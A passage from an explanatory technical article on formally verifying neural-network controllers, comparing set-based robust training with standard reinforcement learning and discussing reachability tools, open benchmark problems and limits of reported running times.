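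The first controller comes from standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour at individual states and does not limit how differently the network may react to neighbouring states. The robust controller comes from a method that trains on sets of states, presented by Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Their method works with two networks. The actor chooses the control input, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. At each training step, the method takes these steps:

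1. Replace the observed state s with a box that extends by ε in every direction.
2. Pass this box through the actor as a zonotope, which encloses every control input the actor could choose for a state in the box.
3. Adjust the actor to increase the critic's estimate for the centre of that zonotope and to reduce the zonotope's width.

For a controller with one output, the actor's training goal in the simpler of two versions is to maximise

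Q(s, c) − (η/ε) ln d,

where Q is the critic's estimate, c the centre of the control inputs, d their width and η a weight. Because of the logarithm, halving the width brings the same benefit whether the set is wide or narrow. The width includes the approximation errors of the neurons, so training favours networks that vary little between nearby states and that zonotopes can enclose tightly.

The robust controller was much easier to verify. In 2026, CORA's time fell from 412 to 2.3 seconds, a factor of about 180, and it no longer had to split. CROWN-Reach's time fell by a factor of six, and it needed 25 parts instead of 640. JuliaReach and, in 2025, NNV could verify only the robust controller. Tools that use different sets from the training method can therefore benefit too.

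The controller's training also affected which of the two fastest tools was faster. CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA on the standard controller, but CORA was ten times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the robust one. So the choice of controller can determine whether splitting or a richer set takes less time, even when the plant, starting set and specification stay the same.

The competition has only one controller of each kind, and the robust one may also steer the robot along a path with more clearance from the obstacle. We therefore can't tell from the verification times how much of the difference is due to the path and how much to the smaller sets of control inputs. Wendl and colleagues provide broader evidence from several control tasks, each with five random seeds. Their agents could be verified under up to nine times as much uncertainty as agents trained with other methods. Training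 against individual attacks made agents more robust to those attacks but did not improve the performance that CORA could guarantee.

Training with sets takes longer. On the navigation task, ten rounds took 2.4 seconds with standard training, 4.4 with sets in the actor only, and 12.4 with sets in both networks. The controllers can also become too cautious. A quadrotor trained with sets in the actor only was the most robust, but it reached its goal more slowly. The training doesn't guarantee safety, so every controller must still be proved safe.

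*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) goes further and designs the controller so that the verifier can treat it as a black box. Its tool, BBReach, proved every instance in the paper's tests, while POLAR proved 24 and Verisig 2.0, which cannot handle the ReLU controllers among them, proved 11. BBReach took almost the same time for large networks as for small ones. This approach avoids enclosing the network but requires control over how the network is built and trained.

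### Two problems that remain open

No tool has proved the spacecraft docking benchmark for its full starting set. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 √(x² + y²).

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. The starting set also leaves almost no margin. Its positions range from 70 to 106 and its velocities from −0.28 to 0.28 in each direction. At the corner nearest the target, the highest speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 2% fails.

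JuliaReach succeeded after halving the velocity range, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198, below the limit at any distance. CORA had the further problem that its enclosure grew out of control over the 40 seconds while simulated trajectories remained stable, so a better way of checking the specification would not be enough.

In CartPole, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. After 8 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within ±0.001. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over the full 10 seconds has to pass through the network 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high control frequency makes the enclosures too conservative.

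CORA verified CartPole in 227 seconds, but only with each radius of the starting set reduced to 40% of its original value. With four state variables, this leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Splitting each variable's full range into three would give 81 parts, each small enough to fit in a box of that size. If each part took 227 seconds, the full proof would take about five hours on one core. That is practical, but the outer parts may be harder to verify, and the competition did not test them.

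### What the running times leave out

CORA and CROWN-Reach represent sets differently and also differ in how they enclose neurons, handle the plant and distribute work across processors, so a faster time for one of them does not show which difference was responsible.

Developers also tune their tools for each benchmark. The CORA team adjusted its parameters for every problem, and the other teams chose partitions such as 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 in advance. The reported times evidently exclude the search for these settings. A user with a new controller would first have to find a suitable partition or polynomial degree.

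Settings and code can greatly affect running time even when the amount of splitting stays the same. On TORA with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach used 240 parts every time, but its running time fell from 25 minutes in 2023 to 232 seconds in 2025 and 66 seconds in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the team lowered the orders of its Taylor models and loosened the error tolerance. The settings did not change between 2025 and 2026, and the speedup came from a rewrite of the Taylor-model software.

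Even on the same server, the tools use the hardware differently. CORA runs in MATLAB, JuliaReach runs in Julia, and immrax compiles its code for parallel processing. CROWN-Reach can use a GPU, but the published server specification lists only a processor and memory. CORA's times also include random simulations, run before the proof begins to find violations. In 2023, these took 5.7 of the 12.7 seconds for the unicycle-model car. Differences of a few seconds on the easy problems are therefore weak evidence about the sets.

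Verification with immrax took only 0.12 seconds for cruise control and 0.04 for each smooth TORA controller, but these times are not comparable with those of the other tools because immrax models the controller as reacting continuously instead of once per cycle. This can change how the system behaves. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the sampled controller meets its specification. For attitude control, the 2026 report is inconsistent, listing a violation in its table but describing the property as verified by immrax in its text.

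The benchmarks also cover only small controllers. None has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs or six outputs. With larger networks, each part of a split set would take longer to analyse, but a polynomial zonotope would also need more order reduction in every layer, so these results do not show which approach would scale better.
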